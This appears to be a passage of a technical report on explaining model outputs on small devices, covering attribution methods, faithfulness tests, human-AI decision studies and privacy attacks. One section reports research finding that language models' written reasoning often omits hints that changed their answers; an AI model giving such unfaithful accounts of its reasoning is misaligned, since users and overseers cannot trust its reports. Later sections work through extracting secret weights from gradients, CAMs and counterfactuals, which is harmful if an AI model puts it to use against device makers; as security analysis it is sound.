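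attribution of *x*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × average of ∂*f* / ∂*x*ᵢ along the line

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, so developers can easily check the calculation.

Sundararajan and colleagues estimated that each explanation takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found that 128 were enough for AlexNet, an older image classifier.

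### Covering parts of the input

Other methods need no gradients. They run the model on altered inputs and observe how the output changes. Occlusion covers one region at a time:

importance of region *r* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *r* covered)

Occluding a 224 × 224 picture one 16 × 16-pixel square at a time takes 197 forward passes, one for each of the 196 squares and one for the original. Occlusion can miss a region that repeats information found elsewhere in the picture, because covering only one of the two regions changes the model's output little.

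LIME hides many regions at once:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar pixels.
2. Hide random sets of patches and run the model on each altered picture.
3. Give more weight, π, to altered pictures that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the patches left visible, by minimising Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *w*₀ − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ)².

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if patch *i* is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the fitted *w*ᵢ is the patch's attribution. Singh and Roy (2026) report in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* that LIME takes more than 1,000 forward passes.

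Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, presented a method that doesn't divide the picture into patches. It multiplies the picture by *N* random masks that darken parts of it, and scores each pixel *p* by

*S*(*p*) ≈ Σₙ *f*(*x* ⊙ *M*ₙ) *M*ₙ(*p*) / (*N* × average mask value)

A pixel scores highly if the model's output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. The masks begin as small random grids, which the software enlarges smoothly because sharp edges could themselves affect the model's output.

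### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a model's output among its features by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the output. Suppose a heart monitor calculates an alarm score from heart rate, rhythm and movement. Until a measurement is added, the software uses a typical value in its place.

| Visible measurements | Alarm score |
|---|---|
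| None | 0.10 |
| Heart rate | 0.30 |
| Rhythm | 0.40 |
| Movement | 0.10 |
| Heart rate and rhythm | 0.90 |
| Heart rate and movement | 0.20 |
| Rhythm and movement | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.80 |

If the software adds heart rate, then rhythm, then movement, the score goes from 0.10 to 0.30, 0.90 and 0.80. The measurements therefore contribute 0.20, 0.60 and −0.10. The other orders give different contributions:

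| Order | Heart rate | Rhythm | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, rhythm, movement | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Heart rate, movement, rhythm | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Rhythm, heart rate, movement | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Rhythm, movement, heart rate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Movement, heart rate, rhythm | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Movement, rhythm, heart rate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.30** | **0.45** | **−0.05** |

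The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 0.70, the difference between the full score and the score with everything hidden. Movement slightly lowers the alarm, since exercise is a harmless reason for a fast heartbeat. For *n* features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ over sets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are visible.

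The six orders need only eight runs of the model, one for each set of visible measurements. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, because every existing set can occur with or without it. Exact computation therefore takes 2ⁿ runs for n features, or about a million for 20 features and about 10⁵⁹ for the 196 squares of the picture. Developers usually sample some of the orders instead, which takes about one run per feature for each order.

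Reasonable explanation methods can disagree even when computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, given inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the 1, while Shapley values credit half to each number. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

The table compares the costs of the methods, using the camera that runs its model 30 times a second. The times exclude backward passes.

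| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time for the forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 1, already made | 0 | none extra |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, partial | 0.03 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, 128 steps | 128 | 128 | 4.3 seconds |
| Occlusion, 196 squares | 197 | 0 | 6.6 seconds |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 1,000 | 0 | 33 seconds |
| RISE, 1,000 masks | 1,000 | 0 | 33 seconds |
| Shapley, 20 regions, 100 sampled orders | about 2,000 | 0 | 67 seconds |
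| Shapley, 20 regions, exact | 1,048,576 | 0 | 9.7 hours |

### Why many devices cannot compute gradients

Apps can typically call only one function in a model in LiteRT, Google's format for phones, and that function runs a forward pass. Google's *On-Device Training with LiteRT* shows how to add gradients. The developer writes a gradient function in the original TensorFlow model and exports it before converting the model. The example also needs operations from the full TensorFlow library, because LiteRT has only some of them built in. Its function computes gradients for the weights, so Grad-CAM would need a different one.

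LiteRT's version for microcontrollers, whose core fits in 16 KB, supports even fewer operations, and Google states that it does not support training on the device. A backward pass also needs extra memory, and because rounding creates flat steps in an 8-bit model, the developer must approximate its gradients. A recent phone can run a backward pass, however. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (2025) reports doing so with language models on an iPhone 15 Pro Max.

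A device that cannot compute gradients can still produce a CAM or, if the user can wait a few seconds, cover parts of the picture. A developer can also compute explanations for many pictures on a server and train a small explainer network to predict them. The device then needs only one small extra forward pass. Singh and Roy point out that such explainers need separate training and do not carry over from one explanation method to another. The explainers may also be wrong about unusual inputs, including adversarial examples.

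Some models need no separate explanation method. The three-pixel skin-check model from the earlier example calculates 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + *x*₃ − 0.5. Pixels of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40 contribute 1.00, −0.60 and 0.40, and subtracting the constant gives the score of 0.30. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same three contributions. For a small decision tree, the explanation is the list of comparisons that led to its answer. Such models suit a handful of sensor measurements better than photographs, where a single pixel means little.

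A device can save the input and compute the explanation later, for example while charging. It must also keep the exact model version and preprocessing settings, or the explanation may describe a different calculation from the one that produced the original output. Waiting also means keeping an input, such as a photograph, that a more private design might have deleted.

### Deleting and inserting regions

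Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests of faithfulness. The deletion test removes the regions that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records the model's confidence in its original answer. If the map is faithful, confidence falls quickly. The insertion test starts with a blurred picture and restores the same regions in the same order. Confidence should then rise quickly if the map is faithful.

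Each test's score is the area under the confidence curve. If confidence starts at 90% and falls to 40%, 20%, 10% and 10% as the deletion test removes the picture a quarter at a time, the area is 0.30. A worse map might give 90%, 85%, 80%, 50% and 10%, for an area of 0.66. A lower score is better for deletion, and a higher score is better for insertion.

These tests don't depend on what people expect to see. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful map should highlight the road, even though a person might call that a mistake.

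But the altered pictures can mislead the model in new ways. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval piece of a picture on a plain background may look like a balloon. Sundararajan and colleagues found no test of this kind that separated the effects of unnatural pictures from faults in the model or the explanation method.

The two tests can also favour different maps. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), compact maps tend to score better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at 0.50. But its deletion score of 0.044 was about three times that of DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards through the network. Developers should therefore report both tests and say how they removed the regions.

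### Choosing a map for a microcontroller

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues, August 2026) presents a framework for choosing an explanation method for a microcontroller. A language model suggests up to five methods for a given purpose, such as clinical use. Fixed rules then discard those that do not suit the chip, including Grad-CAM, which the framework allows only on a larger computer. The framework compares the rest on faithfulness, resource use and stability (how little the explanation map changes when the picture shifts slightly and gains some noise).

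The researchers tried it on a small classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion, using 2,004 test pictures. They compared 67 settings, most of them simplified versions of CAM:

| Map | Faithfulness score | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CAM | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Only cells above 90% of the peak value | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| CAM shrunk to a single cell | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The single-cell map looks the same for every picture, which makes it perfectly stable but also means it explains nothing. The framework still kept some equally uninformative maps among its best compromises because no other map beat them on stability. The final selection step chose the ordinary CAM for all three purposes.

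The faithfulness score combines deletion, insertion and a related measure, each scaled so that the worst of the 67 settings gets 0 and the best gets 1. A score of 0.94 is therefore relative to the other settings and does not mean that the map is 94% faithful. The comparison left out Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE, so it shows only that CAM did better than its simplified versions. The classifier was only 66.8% accurate. About two thirds of the pictures in this collection show ordinary moles, so a model that always gave that answer would do about as well.

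The researchers estimated memory use for an assumed chip with 512 KB of working memory, of which the model would use 200 KB and a CAM 27.6 KB. The 200 KB figure looks too low unless the software processes the picture in pieces, because one colour picture of this size takes 147 KB and the first layer's output another 196 KB. The researchers measured running times on a larger computer and did not put the model on a microcontroller. They also did not compare the maps with outlines of the lesions or ask doctors to judge them.

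### Explanations from a server

A server can run LIME or Shapley sampling much faster than a small device, but the device has to send it the input. In the system that Singh and Roy proposed in February 2026, a request contains the input, the identity of the model and device, and the required quality and speed. The skin-check app would therefore have to send the photograph of the mole off the phone, losing much of the privacy that local processing was meant to provide. The system also turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and uses the embedding to search for similar earlier requests. The stored explanations may also reveal sensitive information, so Singh and Roy recommend encrypting them in sensitive applications.

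If the system finds a similar input with the same prediction, it reuses the stored explanation. Otherwise it computes a new one. Singh and Roy tested this with factory inspection, vehicles and patient monitoring:

| Where the explanation comes from | Average time | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| The device | 127 ms | 0.941 |
| A cloud server | 95 ms | 0.945 |
| A nearby server, without stored explanations | 68 ms | not given |
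| The proposed system | 42 ms | 0.923 |

Fidelity here measures how closely the explanation's simple model predicts the real model's output. The system answered 72% of requests from stored explanations and was 38% faster than the nearby server without stored explanations. It needs two to four hours to store enough explanations to be useful, and devices with less than 1 GB of memory may struggle to run its software, which rules out microcontrollers.

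The savings may be different for image models. Singh and Roy report that a LIME explanation takes 127 ms and needs at least 1,000 forward passes, which leaves at most about 0.13 ms per pass. Only a very small model could run that fast on the Raspberry Pi and Jetson Nano boards they used.

Reuse can also produce a wrong explanation. After a model update, the system checks a stored explanation with 15 altered inputs, which caught 95.5% of the outdated ones. If the model has not changed, the system relies on the similarity of the inputs, the matching prediction and the quality score stored with the old explanation. Two photographs of moles may be similar enough to match even if the suspicious area is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The reused heat map would then highlight the wrong place.

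### Explanations after compression

A server may also hold the full-precision model, while the phone runs a quantized one. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, tested whether the two versions have the same explanations. They trained five image classifiers to tell pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles, then rounded the weights to 8 and 4 bits. The table shows the correlation between the heat maps of the full-precision and quantized versions, where 1 means a perfect match.

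| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Accuracy fell only slightly, so it did not reveal these changes. The changes were largest in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, the two networks small enough to be likely choices for a phone. When rounding turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the Grad-CAM maps usually highlighted different parts of the picture.

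Maps computed on the quantized models did about as well in deletion and insertion tests as those computed on the originals, with a few exceptions, such as LIME on the 4-bit VGG19. An explanation computed on the quantized model can therefore still be faithful to that model. The risk is in computing it on the full-precision model and presenting it as the reason for the phone's answer. A server that computes explanations should use the same quantized file and preprocessing as the device.

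Rabbi and colleagues used small two-class datasets and rounded only the weights. Most accelerators also round the intermediate values, which could change the maps further.

Pruning sometimes makes explanations more faithful. *Smaller is Better* (2025) found this for gradient-based maps of traffic-sign classifiers. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), removing 10–20% of a network improved plain gradient maps, but integrated gradients improved only with heavier pruning.

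### When a language model explains itself

A language model on a phone can write out the reasons for its answer, which takes one forward pass per token and no special software. But training rewards correct answers and plausible text, and nothing in how the model generates text forces its stated reasons to match the calculation behind its answer.

Researchers test a model's stated reasoning by changing the reasoning or the question and observing the effect. If they insert a mistake into the written reasoning and the answer stays the same, the answer probably did not depend on that step. They can also replace the reasoning with meaningless filler, or add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

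*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available models that write out their reasoning. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. When a hint changed the answer, a separate language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. On average, the reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7% of cases. The rates for the two models closest to phone size, with 7 and 9 billion weights, were 56.9% and 60.9%. Size explained little of the variation, since two models with 32 billion weights scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

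How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint also depended on the type of hint. The rate was only 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, compared with 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

The exact rates depend on how the replies are judged. A different method applied to the same replies gave the two small models 80.2% and 67.4%. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models suppress this information, though final answers may omit it simply because they are short. In either case, users who see only the final answer miss most mentions of the hint.

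Young ran the models through an online service, whereas a phone would usually run a more compressed version. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of 4-bit and 8-bit quantization on six models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The faithfulness of the models' written explanations fell by at most 3.9% on average. In a user study, 48 people rated explanations from quantized models up to 8.5% less trustworthy or coherent.

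Some drops were much larger than these averages. On one task, a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B passed a hint test 41.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% at full precision and 92.0% for an 8-bit version made with the same method. A 4-bit version made with another method scored 91.0%.

For an important decision, the app can also test the assistant's stated reason. If the assistant recommends declining an invitation because of another appointment, the app can remove that appointment from the input and run the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, the appointment was probably not the deciding reason. This check takes about as much time and energy as a second reply.

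## What operators, regulators and end users need from an explanation

Even a faithful heat map may not help anyone decide what to do. An operator has to act on an output or override it, often within seconds. A regulator or accident investigator has to reconstruct what happened and judge whether the whole system is safe enough to stay in use. An end user wants to know why the system produced an output, whether they can contest it, and what would have changed it. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* therefore asks researchers to specify the user, the task and the decision that an explanation should support.

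### One false alarm, explained three times

Suppose an 81-year-old woman wears a pendant that detects falls. It contains a motion sensor, an air-pressure sensor that registers changes in height, a microcontroller, a loudspeaker and a button. She drops into a low armchair and dozes off. The model classifies this as a fall, and the pendant alerts a call centre.

The operator at the call centre needs to know how reliable the alarm is and what commonly causes false ones. The model's score of 0.86 would be misleading, because it looks like an 86% chance of a fall. If a typical wearer falls twice a year, and the pendant detects 95% of falls but also raises one false alarm a month, it raises 1.9 correct alarms and 12 false ones a year. Only about one alarm in seven is then a real fall. The operator could see this message:

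> The device detected a possible fall at 14:32. It recorded a hard landing, then no movement for 20 seconds. About 1 in 7 alarms is a real fall. Sitting down hard often causes false alarms. Speak to the wearer now. If she does not answer within 60 seconds, send a responder.

Many explanations of a model's output leave out what the user should do about it. According to *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of AI in factories, data scientists can interpret scores for individual features, but workers on the factory floor can rarely act on them. For example, one system it describes estimates workers' fatigue, mainly from chest movement and maximum heart rate. A supervisor who knows which features the estimate relies on still doesn't know whether to give someone a break.

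An investigator has more time than the operator but depends on what the pendant and the call centre saved:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Time | 4 March, 14:32:07; clock last corrected at 09:00 |
| Software | model 3.2 (8-bit) and its hash; preprocessing 1.4 |
| Input | landing at 3.1 g; height change of −0.5 m; 20 seconds without movement; 30-second recording |
| Output | score 0.86; alarm threshold 0.80 |
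| Response | operator spoke to the wearer at 14:33; no fall |
| Tests of model 3.2 | detected 190 of 200 staged falls; false alarms in 24 of 200 hard landings in chairs |

With the recording and the exact software, the investigator can rerun the model and check that the score is 0.86. The test results show that the maker knew about this weakness. To judge the product as a whole, the investigator also needs the alarm rates of all pendants with the same model and reports of falls the pendants missed. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* recommends logs that record software versions, because an error can come from the model, its installation, its user or a change in the data.

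The wearer needs something shorter and plainer:

> Your pendant called for help because it measured a drop in height, a hard landing and 20 seconds without movement. You had only sat down, so this was a false alarm. If you had moved during those 20 seconds, the pendant would not have called. You can cancel a false alarm by pressing the button. If this keeps happening, you can call us and a technician will check your pendant.

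The sentence about moving is a counterfactual, meaning that it describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The maker should check it by replacing the still part of the recording with movement and running the model again, which takes one forward pass. Even a correct counterfactual can be bad advice. If wearers get used to moving after every hard landing, they might prevent the alarm after a real fall, so the message recommends the button instead.

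### No screen, no connection and little storage

During the alarm, the pendant can only play a short message, such as "Calling for help. Press the button to cancel." The full explanation can follow in an app or a letter. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) similarly distinguishes showing people what a system is doing now from explaining afterwards why it did something.

If the connection is weak, the pendant should send the alarm first and the details later. A text message holds 140 bytes, which is enough for the time, the score, the model version and a code that the call centre's software turns into a sentence. If there is no connection, the wearer needs to know that nobody has received the alarm.

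Storage limits what an investigator can learn. Recording three motion channels 50 times a second, at 2 bytes per reading, produces 300 bytes a second, or about 26 MB a day. The model and the program already fill most of the pendant's flash memory. If 100 KB is free, the pendant can keep eleven 30-second recordings or more than 1,500 summaries of 64 bytes each. The summaries cover many more events, but an investigator cannot rerun the model on them.

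If the pendant saves data only when it raises an alarm, a missed fall leaves no record. It could also save recordings that scored just below the alarm threshold, and the minute before anyone presses the button.

Other fall detectors monitor a room with a camera or radar, and might raise an alarm when a visiting grandchild rolls on the floor. Visitors never chose the device and have no app or account, much like the patients whom the Verkada intruder watched. They need a notice in the room stating what the device records, who receives the data, how long the recipients keep it and whom to contact. They also need a way to have the device switched off.

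### Do explanations improve decisions?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI support did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average.

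The relative skill of the human and the AI mattered more. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

An average over such different tasks can hide cases where explanations help. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments. In one, factory workers at Siemens made 9,600 checks of electronic products. In the other, 113 radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. All participants saw the AI's score, and half also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on normal and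 abnormal cases.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed correct AI advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong AI advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heat maps helped both the factory workers and the radiologists overall, but only the workers caught more of the AI's mistakes. One likely reason is that the workers could quickly check any highlighted spot against a picture of a faultless product, whereas radiologists have no picture of the same patient without lesions.

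Other medical results are mixed. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations to the AI's diagnosis raised the average balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, but 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

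A user's expertise also matters, for example in an app that checks moles. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a study of skin diagnosis by researchers at MIT and elsewhere. Laypeople became more accurate with AI support, largely because they deferred to a good model. They deferred most when a language model explained the diagnosis, and they trusted its explanations whether right or wrong. Primary care clinicians were better at recognising the AI's mistakes, and did best when they saw only its prediction.

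*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats of AI advice in an experiment with 101 radiologists and 20 cases. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy. When the first diagnosis on the list and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists chose that diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other two formats.

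Part of the advantage came from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant when the analysis included only cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong. That comparison also left out many cases in which AI support could make a difference.

Drivers have much less time than radiologists. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, reports that drivers take an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from an automated car. In *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a car can give the reason later. They had 45 drivers use a simulated car that could not handle thick fog or sharp curves. One group heard only "Take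 over!" A second group also heard the cause, such as "Sharp curve". A third heard the cause and then, after switching the automation back on, the exact limit, such as a curve radius of less than 230 metres.

After 13 practice drives, the warning failed just before a sharp curve. Seven of the 15 drivers in the first group crashed, six in the second and one in the third. The later explanation seems to have taught drivers when to expect trouble, without measurably increasing their workload. But the groups were small, and all the drivers were aged 22 to 28.

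*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (August 2026), a simulator study with 64 drivers, found that explanations did not make drivers take over faster but reduced deviations in steering angle by 58%. They also greatly increased trust, which is an advantage only if the car is trustworthy.

### Over-reliance and what reduces it

Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance, which means following an AI's advice when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. According to Michigan Engineering, half saw the AI's advice with heat maps and half saw the advice alone. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. Deliberately biased models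 lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with heat maps, even though these could reveal that the model was using irrelevant information.

One remedy is to make people think before they accept the advice. The researchers in Zewe's article suggest asking users for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's explanation, because people who saw the explanation first deferred to it more. Another option is to give only part of the explanation. de Jong, Paananen and Tag tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) with 474 people, who looked for the shortest route through a network or corrected a text. Partial explanations made them less likely to follow wrong suggestions, although the effect depended on the difficulty of the task and on how much people enjoy thinking hard.

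Specific warnings also seem to work better than general ones. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) told some participants about a particular weakness of the AI. Those participants did better than the others, especially when the AI made mistakes, and trusted it no less after using it. Telling people to question every suggestion tended to make their performance worse, according to Paderborn University's *AI study shows*. This supports mentioning hard landings in chairs in the operator's message, rather than adding a general warning that the AI can be wrong.

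People also need to learn whether their answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the experiments in the 2024 review. When people received explanations but never learned the correct answers, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both explanations and correct answers, they and the AI did 0.30 standard deviations better. The second estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 24 results, and none of the experiments varied the feedback directly.

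A call centre could apply these findings by having operators speak to the wearer before seeing the alarm's score, and by later telling the operators which alarms were real. A driver with three seconds to react has to learn about the car's limits beforehand.

### Interpretable models or thorough testing instead

An unfaithful explanation can do harm even when the model's answer is right. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, incorrect explanations alongside correct advice led people to learn faulty reasoning and understand the task less well afterwards.

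The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly. For example, the pendant could raise an alarm if the impact of landing exceeds 2.5 g, the height drops by more than 0.3 metres and the wearer stays still for 20 seconds. Like a small decision tree, this rule needs no separate explanation, and it takes up almost no memory.

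*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues for verifying AI models rather than explaining them, partly because explanations can make people worse at noticing an AI's errors. A patient does not need to know how a fall detector works if thorough tests show that it detects falls.

Both alternatives have limits. The simple rule would miss someone who slides slowly out of bed, because there is no hard landing, while a neural network might learn to recognise such falls. Tests measure how often a model is wrong, but an operator cannot use them to identify which of today's alarms is false. The heat maps at Siemens helped workers find individual errors of this kind.

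Testing can also include the people who use the explanations. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested AI recommendations and explanations with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses (AONL, *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*), who had to recognise emergencies. Accurate predictions improved the participants' performance by 50–60%, but inaccurate ones sharply reduced it. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, the researchers describe their method, which measures how people perform when the AI does well, moderately and badly.

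The pendant's maker could do the same with call-centre staff, using staged alarms, some real and some false, shown with and without the reasons. If the reasons do not help operators tell real alarms from false ones, the maker should remove them from the operator's message and keep them in the investigator's log.

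## How the protections interfere with one another

A device's explanations of its answers can reveal the model's weights, even if the maker has encrypted them. Adversarial training can make it easier to identify people in the training data, and noise added to protect those people's privacy can make the model easier to fool. A maker that combines protections therefore has to test them together.

### Explanations that reveal the weights

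The three-pixel skin-check model calculates 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + *x*₃ − 0.5. Its gradient is (2, −3, 1) for every picture, which is the complete list of its weights. One ordinary score then gives the constant. As Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, point out, this holds for every linear model:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · *x*, so ∇*f*(*x*) = *w*

Showing contributions instead of the gradient does not protect the gradient, because anyone who has the picture can recover it by dividing each contribution by its pixel value. For pixels of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, the contributions were 1.00, −0.60 and 0.40, which gives a gradient of 2, −3 and 1.

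A network with one layer of ReLU neurons takes a few more steps. Its gradient is the sum of the weights of the neurons that are switched on, each multiplied by its output weight. Suppose the secret network is

*f*(*x*) = 2 max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + 3 max(0, *x*₂)

and the attacker asks for the gradient at three points on a line:

| Input | Neurons switched on | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | first | (2, −2) |
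| (1, 0.5) | both | (2, 1) |
| (1, 2) | second | (0, 3) |

The gradient changes by (0, 3) between the first two points, which gives the second neuron's weights. Between the last two it changes by (−2, 2), which gives the first neuron's weights with their signs reversed. The model's ordinary outputs show which signs are correct. The output at (1, −1) is 4, but a neuron with weights (−2, 2) would contribute nothing there, so the first neuron's weights are (2, −2).

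In general, the attacker finds the switching points by binary search. Milli and colleagues proved that recovering a network with *h* neurons takes on the order of *h* log *h* queries, regardless of the number of inputs, provided that the neurons' weights are linearly independent. An attacker who sees only outputs needs more queries, by a factor roughly equal to the number of inputs.

The proof does not cover deeper networks, but gradients help there too. In Milli and colleagues' experiments, a copy of a small digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. MEGEX, a later attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, needed 2.5 million queries with gradients to reach an accuracy that took 20 million without them. At 30 answers a second, the attack would take about one day with gradients and almost eight without, if the device can return gradients that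 quickly. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 attacks that use explanations.

An attacker who owns the device can run the model as often as they like, so a LIME or occlusion map gives them little that they could not work out from their own queries. An exported gradient is more useful to them, because rounding in an 8-bit model otherwise hides the gradient from anyone who estimates it by making small changes to the input.

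Even a coarse CAM can reveal secret weights if part of the model is exposed. Suppose the convolutional layers run outside the TEE, and only the 576 weights that turn feature maps into a melanoma score are secret. Each raw CAM gives the attacker 49 equations in those weights, one for each cell. Twelve pictures, if varied enough, give 588 equations, which is enough to solve for all the weights, apart from rounding errors. A manufacturer can make this harder by showing only a few shaded regions and keeping the raw CAM values inside the TEE.

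### Counterfactuals and the decision boundary

A counterfactual usually describes an input just across the model's decision boundary. For a linear model, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is proportional to the weights. The melanoma in the earlier example has a score of 0.30, and the nearest picture on the boundary differs from it by about (−0.043, 0.064, −0.021), which is in the same ratio as the weights, 2 : −3 : 1. An attacker can therefore use one counterfactual to copy all the model's decisions, although not the scale of its scores.

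For other models, the attacker needs more queries. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack by Aïvodji and colleagues that sent 1,000 queries to a model of census data and trained a surrogate on the answers, which included counterfactuals. The surrogate agreed with the original model about 93% of the time. Khouna and colleagues reconstructed decision trees and random forests exactly. An attacker who needs so few queries may look like an ordinary customer, which makes query limits less effective.

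Adding noise to the counterfactuals reduces the leak but makes them worse advice. In one test in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025), more noise raised a measure of how unrealistic the counterfactuals were from 0.356 to 3.289. Small amounts of noise made model extraction only slightly less successful. A device can reveal less by offering one counterfactual in words, such as the pendant's sentence about moving, than by listing several with exact values.

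A counterfactual explanation has the same mathematical form as an adversarial example, since both are small changes to the input that change the model's output. This matters little when someone wants to know why an emergency pendant called for help, but in an app that checks identities or screens for fraud, an attacker may be able to use the explanation to get past the check.

### Explanations that expose people

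Shokri and colleagues showed in 2021 that attributions can reveal which records were in the training data. A model tends to be confident about its training records, so small changes to them barely affect its output. The gradients that serve as attributions are therefore small and vary little from pixel to pixel. An attacker can guess that a record was in the training data if its attributions vary unusually little.

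This attack looks weak by current standards. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10, the attack found between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Random guessing would find 0.1%.

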